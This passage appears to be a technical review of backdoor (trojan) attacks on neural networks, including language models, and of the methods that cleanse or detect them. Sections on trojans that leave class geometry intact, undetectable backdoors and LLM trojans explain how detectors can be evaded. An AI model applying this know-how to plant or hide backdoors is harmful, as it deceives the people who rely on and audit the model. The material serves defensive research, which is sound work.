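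Yang and colleagues tested nine ordinary attacks, more than Gu and colleagues did. After cleansing, these attacks succeeded 0.53% of the time on average on CIFAR-10. They also tested trojans that stay inactive until the user compresses the model, a common step before running it on a phone. Their ImageNet test used only 12 of the dataset's 1,000 classes, so it was much easier than the name suggests. On a vision transformer with these 12 classes, the method reduced the success rate of the BadNets trigger from 99.82% to 0.27% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Cleansing a ResNet-18 with 500 images took about 22 seconds on one graphics card. Few papers report this time.

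CL-Guard works on individual neurons. It estimates how much each one contributes to predictions on clean images, selects a critical set of about 60%, and trains the network with the rest switched off. A second stage brings back useful neurons while two versions of the network, which share their feature layers, learn from each other. Xiao and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 2.58% over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.11% over nine on Tiny-ImageNet. The small difference between the datasets is a strength, given how badly FT-SAM did on Tiny-ImageNet.

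Their main measure is a security effectiveness index, which combines the two usual numbers:

SEI = 100 × (fall in attack success − loss of clean accuracy) / initial attack success

Xiao and colleagues report an average score of 95.42% for CL-Guard. A single score can hide a large rise in errors. By the same formula, ETF-FT on the ViT with BadNets and 1% clean data would score 89%, although it almost triples the network's errors on ordinary images.

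### A method for language models

The ETF-FT experiments cover only image classifiers. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Locphylax for language models, where a trigger might be a word or phrase in the user's request. The "collapse" in the title refers to a tendency of separate trojans to end up in the same region of the model's last layer, not to neural collapse.

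The defender first adds trojans of their own, with two known triggers and a harmless fixed response. An extra term in the loss pulls the features of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that the features of the attacker's unknown trigger then moved to the same region, and that the harmless response tended to replace the attacker's. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear. This also largely removes the unknown trigger's effect, because that trigger now shares the known triggers' features.

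When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate from at least 95% to 5.88% for Mistral-7B, 2.92% for Llama-3-8B and 4.42% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at about 90% for Llama and Qwen, so these trojans were much harder to remove than the BadNets patch on a ResNet. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The headline average of 4.41% matches the mean for these three models on this one task, although Lin and colleagues describe it as an average across multiple benchmarks.

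These numbers can't be compared with those for ETF-FT, because the models, triggers and definitions of a successful attack are all different. ETF-FT also couldn't be applied to a language model like Llama-3-8B without changes. A language model's final layer has a weight vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 features, and a simplex ETF with that many vectors would need at least 127,999 dimensions.

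## Detecting trojans from class geometry

A detector based on neural collapse, which Gu and colleagues leave to future work, would have to judge a single network of unknown history. NC1 alone gives no usable threshold for this. Gu and colleagues' untrojaned networks have an NC1 of 0.89 on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on GTSRB, compared with 0.88 and 1.35 at a poison rate of 5%. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the trojaned GTSRB network but also the clean CIFAR-100 network. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, any threshold low enough to flag the network with 5% poisoning would also flag the untrojaned one. On GTSRB, any threshold between 0.16 and 1.35 separates the published networks, but only one of them is untrojaned, which is too few to estimate how often other clean GTSRB networks would exceed the threshold.

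### What an NC1 detector would need

Suppose a defender trains n clean networks and flags any suspect whose NC1 is higher than all of theirs. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same training process, each of the n + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest value, so the probability of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). This is 50% with one clean network, 5% with 19, and 1% with 99.

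This calculation holds only if the clean networks match the suspect in everything that affects NC1 apart from the trojan, including the network design, dataset, class sizes and number of epochs. Less obvious settings, such as the learning rate, can matter too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test based on how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights, with the threshold set at the highest score among a group of clean models. Two of six further clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6%. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every trojaned model in that run. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning a network or storing its weights at lower precision can also alter the weights in ways that imitate or hide a trojan.

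The defender also has to measure the suspect and the clean networks on the same kind and number of images. A threshold based on training images would be misleading for a suspect measured on new ones, since features usually collapse less on new images. With n images per class, the measured within-class covariance is on average (n − 1)/n of its true value, because the class mean comes from the same images. If a defender has 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set, n is 5 and the measured covariance is on average 20% too low. Random errors in the class means also make the classes look further apart, which lowers NC1 again, so a clean network measured on the full training set would be a poor baseline for that suspect.

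### Classes that split into two groups

The earliest feature-based detectors search the poisoned training data for a class that consists of two groups. This is a more specific sign of a trojan than a high NC1, because a class that is hard to classify can be widely spread without being split. A tight group of triggered images can also sit beside the genuine ones without widening the class, as in Granziol's network.

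Spectral signatures, the 2018 method that looks for the direction of greatest variation in each class, relies on the displacement d between the groups. If d is large compared with the ordinary scatter, the direction of greatest variation lies close to it. The defender scores each sample by its squared distance from the class mean along that direction and discards the highest scorers. Measured from the class mean, genuine images lie at −pd and triggered images at (1 − p)d, where p is the share of the class that carries the trigger. Ignoring scatter inside the groups, the triggered images have

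((1 − p)/p)²

times the score of the genuine ones. When p is 10%, this ratio is 81 and the triggered images stand out. When p is 47%, as in CIFAR-10 at the 10% poison rate that Gu and colleagues used for cleansing, it is only 1.3. Above one half, the genuine images have the higher scores, so the defender would throw away the wrong ones.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender reduces the features for each label to a few dimensions and divides the samples into two clusters. The clustering algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender judges the class by how unequal in size or how well separated they are. Unequal sizes are a useful clue when the attacker has altered a small part of the class, but not when about half of it carries the trigger.

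*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCAn, which addresses more directly how much spread is normal because it compares each class with the others in the same network. A single NC1 value lacks this comparison. SCAn treats a sample's features as the typical features of its class plus a variation, such as pose or lighting, that has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates this common variation, then fits each class both as one group and as a mixture of two. SCAn flags a class if two groups fit it much better than one and the improvement is far larger than in the other classes.

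All three methods work only if some gap remains between the two groups. They also require the poisoned samples, which the buyer of a finished network doesn't have.

### The sum of a class's weights

A buyer can still inspect the final layer, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that looks for trojans in its weights. In most networks, the features come from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves no negative features, so a positive weight can only raise a class's score. Reese and colleagues explain that the target class must score highest on features from every kind of image once the trigger is present, so positive weights accumulate in its weight vector.

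The defender adds up the weights of each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest sum − second largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

If the sums for nine classes run from −1.5 to 1.5 and the sum for the tenth is 5, Q is 3.5/6.5, or 0.54. The usual 5% cutoff for ten values is about 0.47, so the test would flag this network. The defender needs no images. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in the sums depends on the network design and the dataset, so they suggest setting the cutoff with a large collection of clean and trojaned networks.

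This sum isn't one of the measures of collapse. If a vector of 512 weights has length 1 and sums to zero, adding 0.01 to every weight raises its sum to 5.12 but its length only to 1.025. The target class can therefore have the largest sum even if its weight vector is shorter than the others, as Gu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A perfectly symmetric final layer can also fail the test. If one vector of a ten-class simplex ETF has 512 equal weights, its sum is 22.6 and every other sum is −2.5, which gives the highest possible Q. This happens because Q depends on how the ETF is oriented relative to the individual features, as well as on its lengths and angles.

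*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean networks. The method caught 57.8% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, although they tuned the cutoff separately for each combination of dataset and network design.

The average hides large differences between designs. In a further test with eight patch triggers on CIFAR-10, the sums revealed all the trojaned GoogLeNets and 97% of the ResNet-18s, but only 3% of the VGG-16s and none of the PreAct-ResNet18s. The method failed on that PreAct-ResNet18 because its features can be negative, so the argument about positive weights doesn't apply. It also failed on VGG-16, even though its features are non-negative. A test of the sum alone can miss other ways in which training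 favours the target class. Yu and colleagues point out that training can also lengthen that class's weight vector, change a few of its weights or raise its constant b_k.

### Random vectors in place of images

HTell, proposed by Yu and colleagues, measures how the final layer behaves instead of looking for one particular change in its weights. The defender skips the earlier layers and feeds random probe vectors into the layers that turn features into scores. If the target class takes up too much of the feature space, an unusually large share of the probes should be classified as that class.

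The defender first passes a batch of random-noise images through the network to see what range its features have. For non-negative features, each entry of a probe is a random number between 0 and 1. For features of both signs, it comes from a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range. (A few designs are exceptions.) The network turns each probe into class probabilities, and the usual statistic is the average probability of each class over N probes:

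r_k = (p_1k + … + p_Nk) / N

The averages add up to 1, so a perfectly balanced network would give each of the K classes an average of 1/K. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a trojan and identifies that class as the target. The threshold was 0.179 for one group of ten-class networks and 0.081 for a similar group of 43-class networks.

A short calculation connects HTell to the two kinds of geometry above. For a single linear layer and entries between 0 and 1, the average score of class k is

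s_k/2 + b_k

where s_k is the sum of the class's weights. HTell therefore picks up the same signal as the Trojan Signatures test, together with the constants. A random simplex ETF with equal constants still wouldn't give a balanced result. If it has many features, and its direction is unrelated to the individual features, one class in any given pair beats the other on an average of five-sixths of the probes. A clean and perfectly collapsed network could therefore favour a few classes, so the threshold has to come from real clean networks.

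With normal probes centred on zero, the sums drop out, and the scores have averages b_k and covariance σ²WWᵀ, where σ is the standard deviation of the probe entries. WWᵀ depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, which NC2 also measures for the final layer. If the constants b_k are equal and the weights form a simplex ETF, every class gets the same expected response. On PreAct-ResNet18, where the defender uses these probes, HTell is therefore close to a direct test of the final layer's symmetry. In one comparison, it caught 98.1% of the trojaned networks of that design with 1.1% false alarms, while uniform probes caught 57.1%.

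This supports the idea that trojans make the final layer less symmetric, but it doesn't match the asymmetry that Gu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A shorter weight vector makes a class's scores vary less, which should lower its share of the probes. To stand out, the target class needs a larger constant, a longer weight vector or unusual angles to the other weight vectors.

The table compares HTell with the Trojan Signatures test on the same networks. Each result gives the percentage of trojaned networks caught, then the percentage of clean networks falsely flagged.

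| Dataset | Trojaned networks | Clean networks | Trojan Signatures | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 20 | 15.00 / 45.00 | 100 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 210 | 77 | 52.38 / 7.58 | 98.10 / 3.90 |
| GTSRB | 840 | 91 | 65.24 / 21.98 | 99.05 / 1.10 |
| TinyImageNet | 280 | 44 | 42.50 / 4.55 | 99.29 / 0 |
| All | 1,350 | 232 | 57.78 / 15.51 | 98.96 / 1.72 |

In the full test, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 trojaned networks and falsely flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%), taking about 13 milliseconds per network. When Yu and colleagues varied the poison rate in three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 trojaned networks at a 10% rate and 43 of 48 at 1%.

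Yu and colleagues call the method "data-free". Checking a suspect network requires no images, but calibrating the method requires training data. They trained 85 clean and 485 trojaned networks to choose the probes, the statistic and the threshold for each design, aiming for a false-alarm rate below 5%. Most of the test networks came from the same training recipe, so the low error rates apply to a defender with well-matched reference networks. Yu and colleagues say that finding settings for a new design can be difficult.

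A defender without trusted reference networks could instead rank a collection of networks by their highest average response and examine those at the top. Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 collections with 10 trojaned networks for every 100 clean ones. Average precision, which is 100% when every trojaned network ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100% for the four designs they tried. The ranking still compares only networks of the same design.

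Class imbalance could be producing part of HTell's signal. A poison rate of 10% roughly doubles the size of the target class on CIFAR-10, and a larger class can be expected to get a larger constant. Yu and colleagues describe no control in which clean networks have one class of that size. But imbalance can't explain all of the signal, because one of the attacks they tested, DFBA, modifies the weights of a finished network without using any training data, so it doesn't change the class sizes. HTell detected all 64 networks with this trojan and flagged none of 64 clean ones.

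In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves images of each class to a different class, so the averages may have no single peak. Clean-label attacks may also leave no clear peak. For both, Yu and colleagues compare the whole list of averages with the typical list from clean networks. (Their printed rule flags networks with a high cosine similarity to the clean list, so they presumably mean cosine distance.) This variant caught 693 of 700 all-to-all trojans, with 8 false alarms on 210 clean networks, and 86 of 88 clean-label trojans, with 3 false alarms on 30. Unlike the original method, it doesn't identify a target class.

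The test is easier to evade than these results suggest, because an attacker who knows about it can keep the final layer of a clean network and hide the trojan in the earlier layers.

### Before and after an update

Many organisations keep a model in service for years and fine-tune it on new data. If they trust the old version but not the new data, they have an untrojaned copy to compare the new version with, which the buyer of a finished network lacks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, which was developed for this case.

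The "spectra" in the title are histograms, not the results of a singular value decomposition. For each class, the defender takes the clean test images that the network assigns to that class and records the values in the network's last convolutional layer, before the activation function. The defender rescales these values to lie between −1 and 1, and their histogram is the class's spectrum. After repeating this for the old and new versions of the network, the defender calculates the distance between each class's two histograms. With ten classes, this gives a list x of ten distances.

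Even a clean update changes a network, so the defender needs to know how large these distances normally are. Pasini and colleagues split the original clean training set in half, train a network on one half, fine-tune it on the other and measure the distances. They repeat this 15 times with different splits. From the 15 lists they calculate the average list μ and an estimate Σ of how the distances vary together, and then score the real update:

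D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A distance that varies little between clean updates counts for more in this score than one that varies a lot. If the distances are normally distributed and the estimates are exact, D² has a known distribution, and for ten classes only one clean update in a thousand should score above 29.6. Pasini and colleagues use 29.6 as the threshold.

They tested MIST on ResNet-18 with eight attacks and ten trojaned updates per attack. The datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (faces, sorted into eight classes). They also tested ten clean updates per dataset and then repeated the experiment with an extra clean update beforehand. (In the printed table for this repeat, the columns of counts seem to be in the wrong order, and the false alarms below follow the order that fits the accuracies.)

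| Dataset | Trojaned updates caught | False alarms | False alarms with an extra clean update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Pasini and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95% for the single update. That figure weights trojaned and clean updates equally, and it appears to count the same ten clean networks once for each attack. MIST caught 89% of the trojaned updates. SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to the image, was the hardest to detect on average.

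The false-alarm rate may be higher than the intended 0.1%. There were no false alarms among 40 clean updates, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). After the extra clean update, six of 40 clean networks (15%) set off an alarm, because the reference updates each involved a single round of fine-tuning and no longer matched. The estimate Σ is also weak when there are many classes. On GTSRB, it describes how 43 distances vary together but is based on only 15 examples, and the calculation is possible only with a statistical correction.

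MIST did better than three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, which averaged between 64% and 75% accuracy. But those detectors don't use a trusted earlier version of the model, so the comparison is mainly evidence of how valuable that version is.

MIST caught most of the trojaned updates without using triggered images, so training on poisoned data must have changed how the network represents clean images. This doesn't show that the classes became less collapsed, because a histogram can change without any class becoming more spread out. The clean and poisoned updates also differ in class sizes and label accuracy, as well as in the trigger.

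Still, MIST's design could be adapted into an NC1 detector. A defender could calculate the K per-class NC1 values on the clean test set before and after each reference update, use the changes in place of the histogram distances, and apply the same rule. The defender would then have matched clean networks, a fixed set of images and a false-alarm rate that they could check. The test would also show whether NC1 contains information about trojans that a simple histogram lacks.

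### Detection in the TrojAI programme

In TrojAI, several teams submitted detectors to a test server, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. Successive rounds covered image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. Reese and colleagues score the detectors by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

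One of the simplest detectors was a linear classifier that takes a model's weights as input. The teams trained it on clean and trojaned models from the same round. The table shows the AUC that Reese and colleagues report for its basic version and for the best other detector in each round.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier on weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
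| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a game | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Rounds 10 and 13 had the same task, but the classifier went from nearly perfect to hardly better than guessing. A Purdue University team's trigger inversion method reached 0.96 and 0.93 in the same rounds. A weight-based method can work very well on one collection of models and fail on the next, with no sign of the problem in its earlier results.

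Detecting trojans from a network's weights is difficult partly because its features have no fixed order. Swapping two features along with their weights doesn't change what the network does, but it changes the list of weights that the classifier receives. In models trained from random starting weights, the classifier had an AUC of 0.71 for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 for vision transformers on GTSRB. Sorting the weights within each layer by size, which removes the effect of feature order, raised these to 1.00 and 0.90. For ResNets in round 11, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models typically started from the same pretrained weights, so the original positions probably still carried useful information. Measures of neural collapse avoid this problem because reordering the features doesn't change the spread of a class or the angle between two weight vectors. A future detector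 based on these measures would still need matched clean networks.

Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from the other rounds. Submissions built for round 3 by the team that included UC San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those of rounds 2 and 4. Some later submissions from another team transferred better. Still, a threshold tuned on one collection of image classifiers may not work on another.

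Their account lists the San Diego team's Trojan Signatures test among the weight-based detectors and presents neural collapse as a basis for cleansing when it describes ETF-FT. That description repeats the team's claim that trojans disrupt the symmetry across various datasets and architectures. The claim is broader than the NC1 results support, since NC1 rose clearly only on GTSRB.

Reese and colleagues suggest combining a quick check of the weights with trigger inversion, which can produce the trigger as evidence. The second stage is necessary because of HTell's error rates. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 downloaded models contain a trojan. HTell would flag about 99 of them, along with 209 clean models, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The check would take about two minutes. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, took more than 24 hours for a single vision transformer on TinyImageNet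 when Yu and colleagues ran it. At that speed, one machine would take over 27 years to test all 10,000 models, but about ten months to test the 308 that HTell flagged.

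## Trojans that leave the geometry intact

Class geometry can reveal a trojan only if the trojan disturbs it, and an attacker can try to prevent that. Gu and colleagues tested an attacker who fixes the final layer as a simplex ETF throughout training, so that the poisoned data can't deform it, and found that the trojan still worked.

### A trojan behind a symmetric final layer

The test used a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch and a poison rate of 10%. The table compares this network with two that had an ordinary final layer. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, as percentages.

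| Final layer during the attack | Before cleansing | ETF-FT, 5% clean data | ETF-FT, 1% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 350 epochs | 88.95 / 95.06 | 91.77 / 2.85 | 90.24 / 4.22 |
| Ordinary, 120 epochs | 90.66 / 94.78 | 91.30 / 0.86 | 89.54 / 0.72 |
| Fixed as an ETF | 87.68 / 90.65 | 91.48 / 2.56 | 89.91 / 4.61 |

More than nine in ten triggered images still reached the target class, so Gu and colleagues go too far in taking the lower attack success rate as evidence that trojans are incompatible with neural collapse. The drop of four to five points seems to be based on a single network of each kind, and clean accuracy was lower too. The comparison included no untrojaned network with the same fixed layer, so it's unclear how much of either drop came from fixing the layer. The trojaned vision transformer had an ordinary final layer, yet its attack success rate with the same patch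 was even lower, at 87.06%.

A short calculation explains why a symmetric layer doesn't stop a trojan. Suppose that the weight vectors form an ETF of unit vectors, the constants b_k are equal, and an image's features have length ρ and point along the target class's weight vector. Apart from the shared constant, the target class scores ρ and every other class scores −ρ/(K−1), so the target class leads by

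ρ + ρ/(K−1) = ρK/(K−1)

The target class's score leads the other classes' scores by the same amount whichever class is the target. This lead depends only on the features, so a stop sign with a sticker gets the same scores as a speed-limit sign with the same features. The earlier layers can therefore contain the whole trojan.

Fixing the final layer makes the lengths and angles of its weight vectors perfect by construction. It doesn't determine how tightly the features gather at their class means, and Gu and colleagues don't report NC1 for this network. The test therefore doesn't show whether a working trojan can coexist with full neural collapse, but it does show that a symmetric final layer doesn't guarantee a clean model.

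A defender who found an exact ETF in the final layer could at least infer that somebody had fixed that layer, because ordinary training only comes close to one. But honest developers can fix it too, as Zhihui Zhu, Ding and colleagues did without losing accuracy.

Cleansing worked about as well here as on the network with an ordinary layer and the same default training. The new ETF has a different random orientation from the old one, so the earlier layers have to change even though the old layer was just as symmetric. A defender could therefore miss this trojan when inspecting the weights and still remove it.

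### At least one weaker measure

Gu and colleagues also claim more generally that each clean network was at least as collapsed as its trojaned counterpart on every measure, and more collapsed on at least one.

The paper's table contradicts the claim about the clean networks. It compares five trojaned networks, trained on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with clean ones on seven measures each, for 35 comparisons in total. In four of these, the trojaned network was slightly more collapsed than the clean one. One was NC1 on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 5%, and the other three concerned lengths or angles.

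The claim that at least one measure is weaker does fit the table, but two clean networks would often pass the same test. If the seven measures were independent and each was equally likely to favour either network, the chance that a given network would be weaker on at least one of them would be

1 − (1/2)⁷ ≈ 99%

The real measures are related, so the true chance is lower. Still, a defender would need to know in advance which measure should change and by how much.

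### Few poisoned images

At the lowest poison rate in the table, 1% on CIFAR-100, NC1 was only 3% higher than in the clean network, and both angle measures were slightly better. The lengths of the weight vectors varied almost twice as much, though the enlarged target class could explain this. Even at this rate, about half of the target class carries the trigger, so the table doesn't cover an attack that alters only a small part of that class.

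Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, studied much smaller attacks on CIFAR-10. They used 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class, and measured how well the features of poisoned and genuine images separate. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

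(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 0 when the groups overlap and close to 1 when they are compact and far apart. Six established attacks scored between 0.26, for a blended picture, and 0.47, for the BadNets patch. Even small attacks therefore usually leave two groups in the target class.

NC1 might still miss them. Suppose that both groups have the same total variance σ² and that their means are a distance d apart. With many features, a is typically about √2 σ and b about √(2σ² + d²), which gives a silhouette score of roughly

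1 − 1/√(1 + d²/2σ²)

A score of 0.47 then corresponds to a d of about 2.3σ. The displacement adds p(1 − p)d² to the total variance of the class, as derived earlier for a triggered subgroup. With p at 3%, that is about 15% of σ². Averaged over ten classes, the increase is only 1.5%, which could easily be hidden by the differences between clean training runs. This is a rough guide to NC1, but it shows how a clustering method can easily detect a trojan that barely affects NC1.

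Min and colleagues saw less separation in their plots at a poison rate of 1%, but this may be compatible with Qi and colleagues' result. The plots project hundreds of features onto two dimensions, which can hide a difference along a single direction. They also show test images, whereas Qi and colleagues measured training images, on a different network. With the blended picture as the trigger, a detector called SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to find poisoned samples, removed 96% of the poisoned images when there were 150 and 84% when there were only 50. A low poison rate alone therefore didn't hide the trojan from a defender who had the training data.

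Trojans can also work without strong separation between poisoned and genuine images. Qi and colleagues produced working trojans with silhouette scores of only 0.09 and 0.11, and none of four detectors removed more than 14% of the poisoned images. By the same rough calculation, these trojans would raise the average variance within classes by about 0.1%. Some difference between poisoned and genuine images remained, but finding it required knowing which images were poisoned.

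### Correct labels and several targets

A clean-label attack changes neither the labels nor the class sizes, which removes two possible causes of weaker collapse. NC1 should therefore rise less than in a dirty-label attack with the same number of altered images. This is an inference that Gu and colleagues didn't test.

The features can still reveal such an attack. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues had a silhouette score of 0.40, within the range of the attacks with false labels. SPECTRE removed all of the attack's poisoned images, but activation clustering removed only a third.

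Removing the trojan from a finished network was harder. After FE-tuning, the attack still had a 65% success rate at a poison rate of 1%, and 22% at a poison rate of 0.5%. Surprisingly, the attack with the lower poison rate was easier to remove, and the reason isn't clear from these single figures. ETF-FT could well have difficulty removing the same trojan.

An attack with several target classes can keep equal-sized classes equal. Suppose the trigger moves images from each class to the next in a cycle, and the attacker applies it to a share δ of every class. Each class then gains as many images as it loses. The displacement adds δ(1 − δ)ddᵀ to the covariance of every class, or 0.09ddᵀ if δ is 10%. With ten classes and a single target, the same poison rate adds about 0.25ddᵀ to the target class, an average of 0.025ddᵀ over all ten.

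If the displacements were equally large, the global NC1 could therefore rise more than three times as much with a cycle of targets. But a defender looking for one unusually spread-out class would not find one, because all the classes would have changed by similar amounts. The argument that a trojan must break the symmetry between classes is also weaker here, because this attack has no favoured class.

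A missing outlier can also cause Neural Cleanse to fail, because it looks for a class that needs an unusually small trigger. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that the target class stood out clearly when there was only one. With several target classes, the reconstructed triggers had similar sizes, so Neural Cleanse wrongly classified the networks as clean. Detectors that compare the whole pattern of classes with clean networks, as one version of HTell does, are less vulnerable to this problem.

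### What clean images can reveal

A defender with only clean images can't see the triggered group. Gu and colleagues give no measurements for this case, but their NC4 values on GTSRB provide some indirect evidence. NC4 is the share of training samples that the network assigns to a class other than the one with the nearest mean, calculated for each class and then averaged over all 43 classes.

Only the target class contains triggered images, so it can add at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points, to the average. NC4 was 0% without a trojan, 1.7% at a poison rate of 5%, 6.9% at 10% and 16.8% at 20%. At the two highest rates, at least 4.6 and 14.5 points must have come from the other 42 classes, which contain only clean images.

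Heavy poisoning therefore affected how the network handled some clean images on GTSRB. The triggered images may still have contributed indirectly, because they move the mean of the target class, and a clean image from another class might be closer to that mean than to the mean of its own class. The target class's much larger size is another possible cause. At 5%, the target class alone could account for the whole value.

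A defender with clean images might notice weaker collapse in a heavily poisoned GTSRB network, but there is little reason to expect this at lower poisoning rates. The target class in Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, for example, didn't stand out on clean images.

### Trojans planted without poisoned data

Some attackers edit the weights of a finished network directly. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that takes 73.3 milliseconds on a network with 200 classes. Such attacks use no poisoned training set, which Gu and colleagues' definition of NC1 requires. NC1 on clean images would change only if the edit also moved their features, which attackers have good reason to avoid because it could lower clean accuracy. The final layer may still show signs of the trojan, as it did when HTell detected DFBA.

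An attacker who controls the whole training process has even more freedom. According to Qi and colleagues, several earlier studies assumed this control and made the features of poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable. NC1 need not rise then, but this is again an inference, because those results concern the separation between poisoned and clean features.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain trojans that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight. Because NC1 is quick to calculate, under the same assumptions a threshold on it cannot flag these trojaned networks noticeably more often than clean ones.

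For tests that can read the weights, the proof covers only certain shallow networks with random features. A separate guarantee covers any model, but only against a defender who submits inputs and sees the outputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. For any test, however much computation it uses, they bound the difference

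|Pr(test flags a trojaned network) − Pr(test flags a clean network)| ≤ ε

If ε is 1% and the test falsely flags 5% of clean networks, it catches at most 6% of the trojaned ones. But the proof requires a random first layer that training never changes, as well as limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. An ordinary ResNet or vision transformer doesn't meet these conditions. The trojan is also a different kind, since its owner can change an input greatly while barely changing the output.

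Data poisoning probably can't provide guarantees this strong. Goldwasser and colleagues expected it to fail because methods such as spectral signatures can find poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues' weakly separated trojans make that reason less convincing, though evading four detectors is a much weaker result than evading every efficient test.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a firmer limit for trojans that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned data. If those labels can teach a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to get a model that recognises it about as well. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no trojan that was both effective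 and impossible to reconstruct.

The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the buyer of a suspect model usually doesn't have. Kaneko claims only to reconstruct the rule that sets off the trojan, and treats detecting or removing it as separate problems.

An undetectable trojan might still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise such trojans without detecting them, but they prove that one of their constructions survives further training by gradient descent. Fine-tuning methods such as ETF-FT therefore can't be guaranteed to remove every trojan.

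### Language models

Neural collapse is harder to define for a language model. Many next tokens can acceptably follow the same opening words, so there is no single correct class for the features to gather around. The vocabulary is also usually too large for a simplex ETF. Wu and Papyan found that the properties of collapse emerge only partially in large language models.

A language model fine-tuned as a classifier does have clear classes. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined models that decide whether code contains a defect. In some of them, fine-tuning changed only the final layer, so a trojan should have been especially visible there. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, but the weights of the target class showed no major shift.

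Measures of symmetry are of little use for a classifier with only two classes. Measured from their common centre, the two class means are

m_1 = (μ_1 − μ_2)/2 and m_2 = (μ_2 − μ_1)/2

These vectors always have equal lengths and point in opposite directions, whether or not the network contains a trojan. The NC2 measures for the class means are therefore perfect in every such network.

A test of final-layer weights can miss a trojan in an image classifier too. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* reports one such case, in a network that estimates age. The average weight of the target class rose while the other averages fell, but the test failed because the rise was small and the class had started with an unusually low average. A defender with a copy of the network from before the attack would have seen the change.

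Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words and found that the variance within classes, relative to the separation between them, fell sharply as the models learned a trojan. At first sight this is the opposite of the result on GTSRB, but Parekh used a different measure:

(1/C) [trace(S_1)/trace(S_B) + … + trace(S_C)/trace(S_B)]

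where C is the number of classes. Unlike the normalised NC1, it divides one total variance by another, so it also counts scatter in directions that don't separate the classes. Parekh calculated it on triggered inputs alone, whereas Gu and colleagues combined triggered and genuine images in the target class.

Most of the fall in the ratio also seems to come from the classes moving apart. On one set of true-or-false logic problems, the ratio dropped from 647,367 to 56, a factor of about 11,600. The reported distance between centres grew from 0.2 to 14.5. If this is the distance between the two class means, its square grew by a factor of about 5,300, so the variance within classes fell by only about half. After a longer training run, the ratio was 1.0 and the distance 163.4, which on the same assumption implies about the same variance within classes as before the attack.

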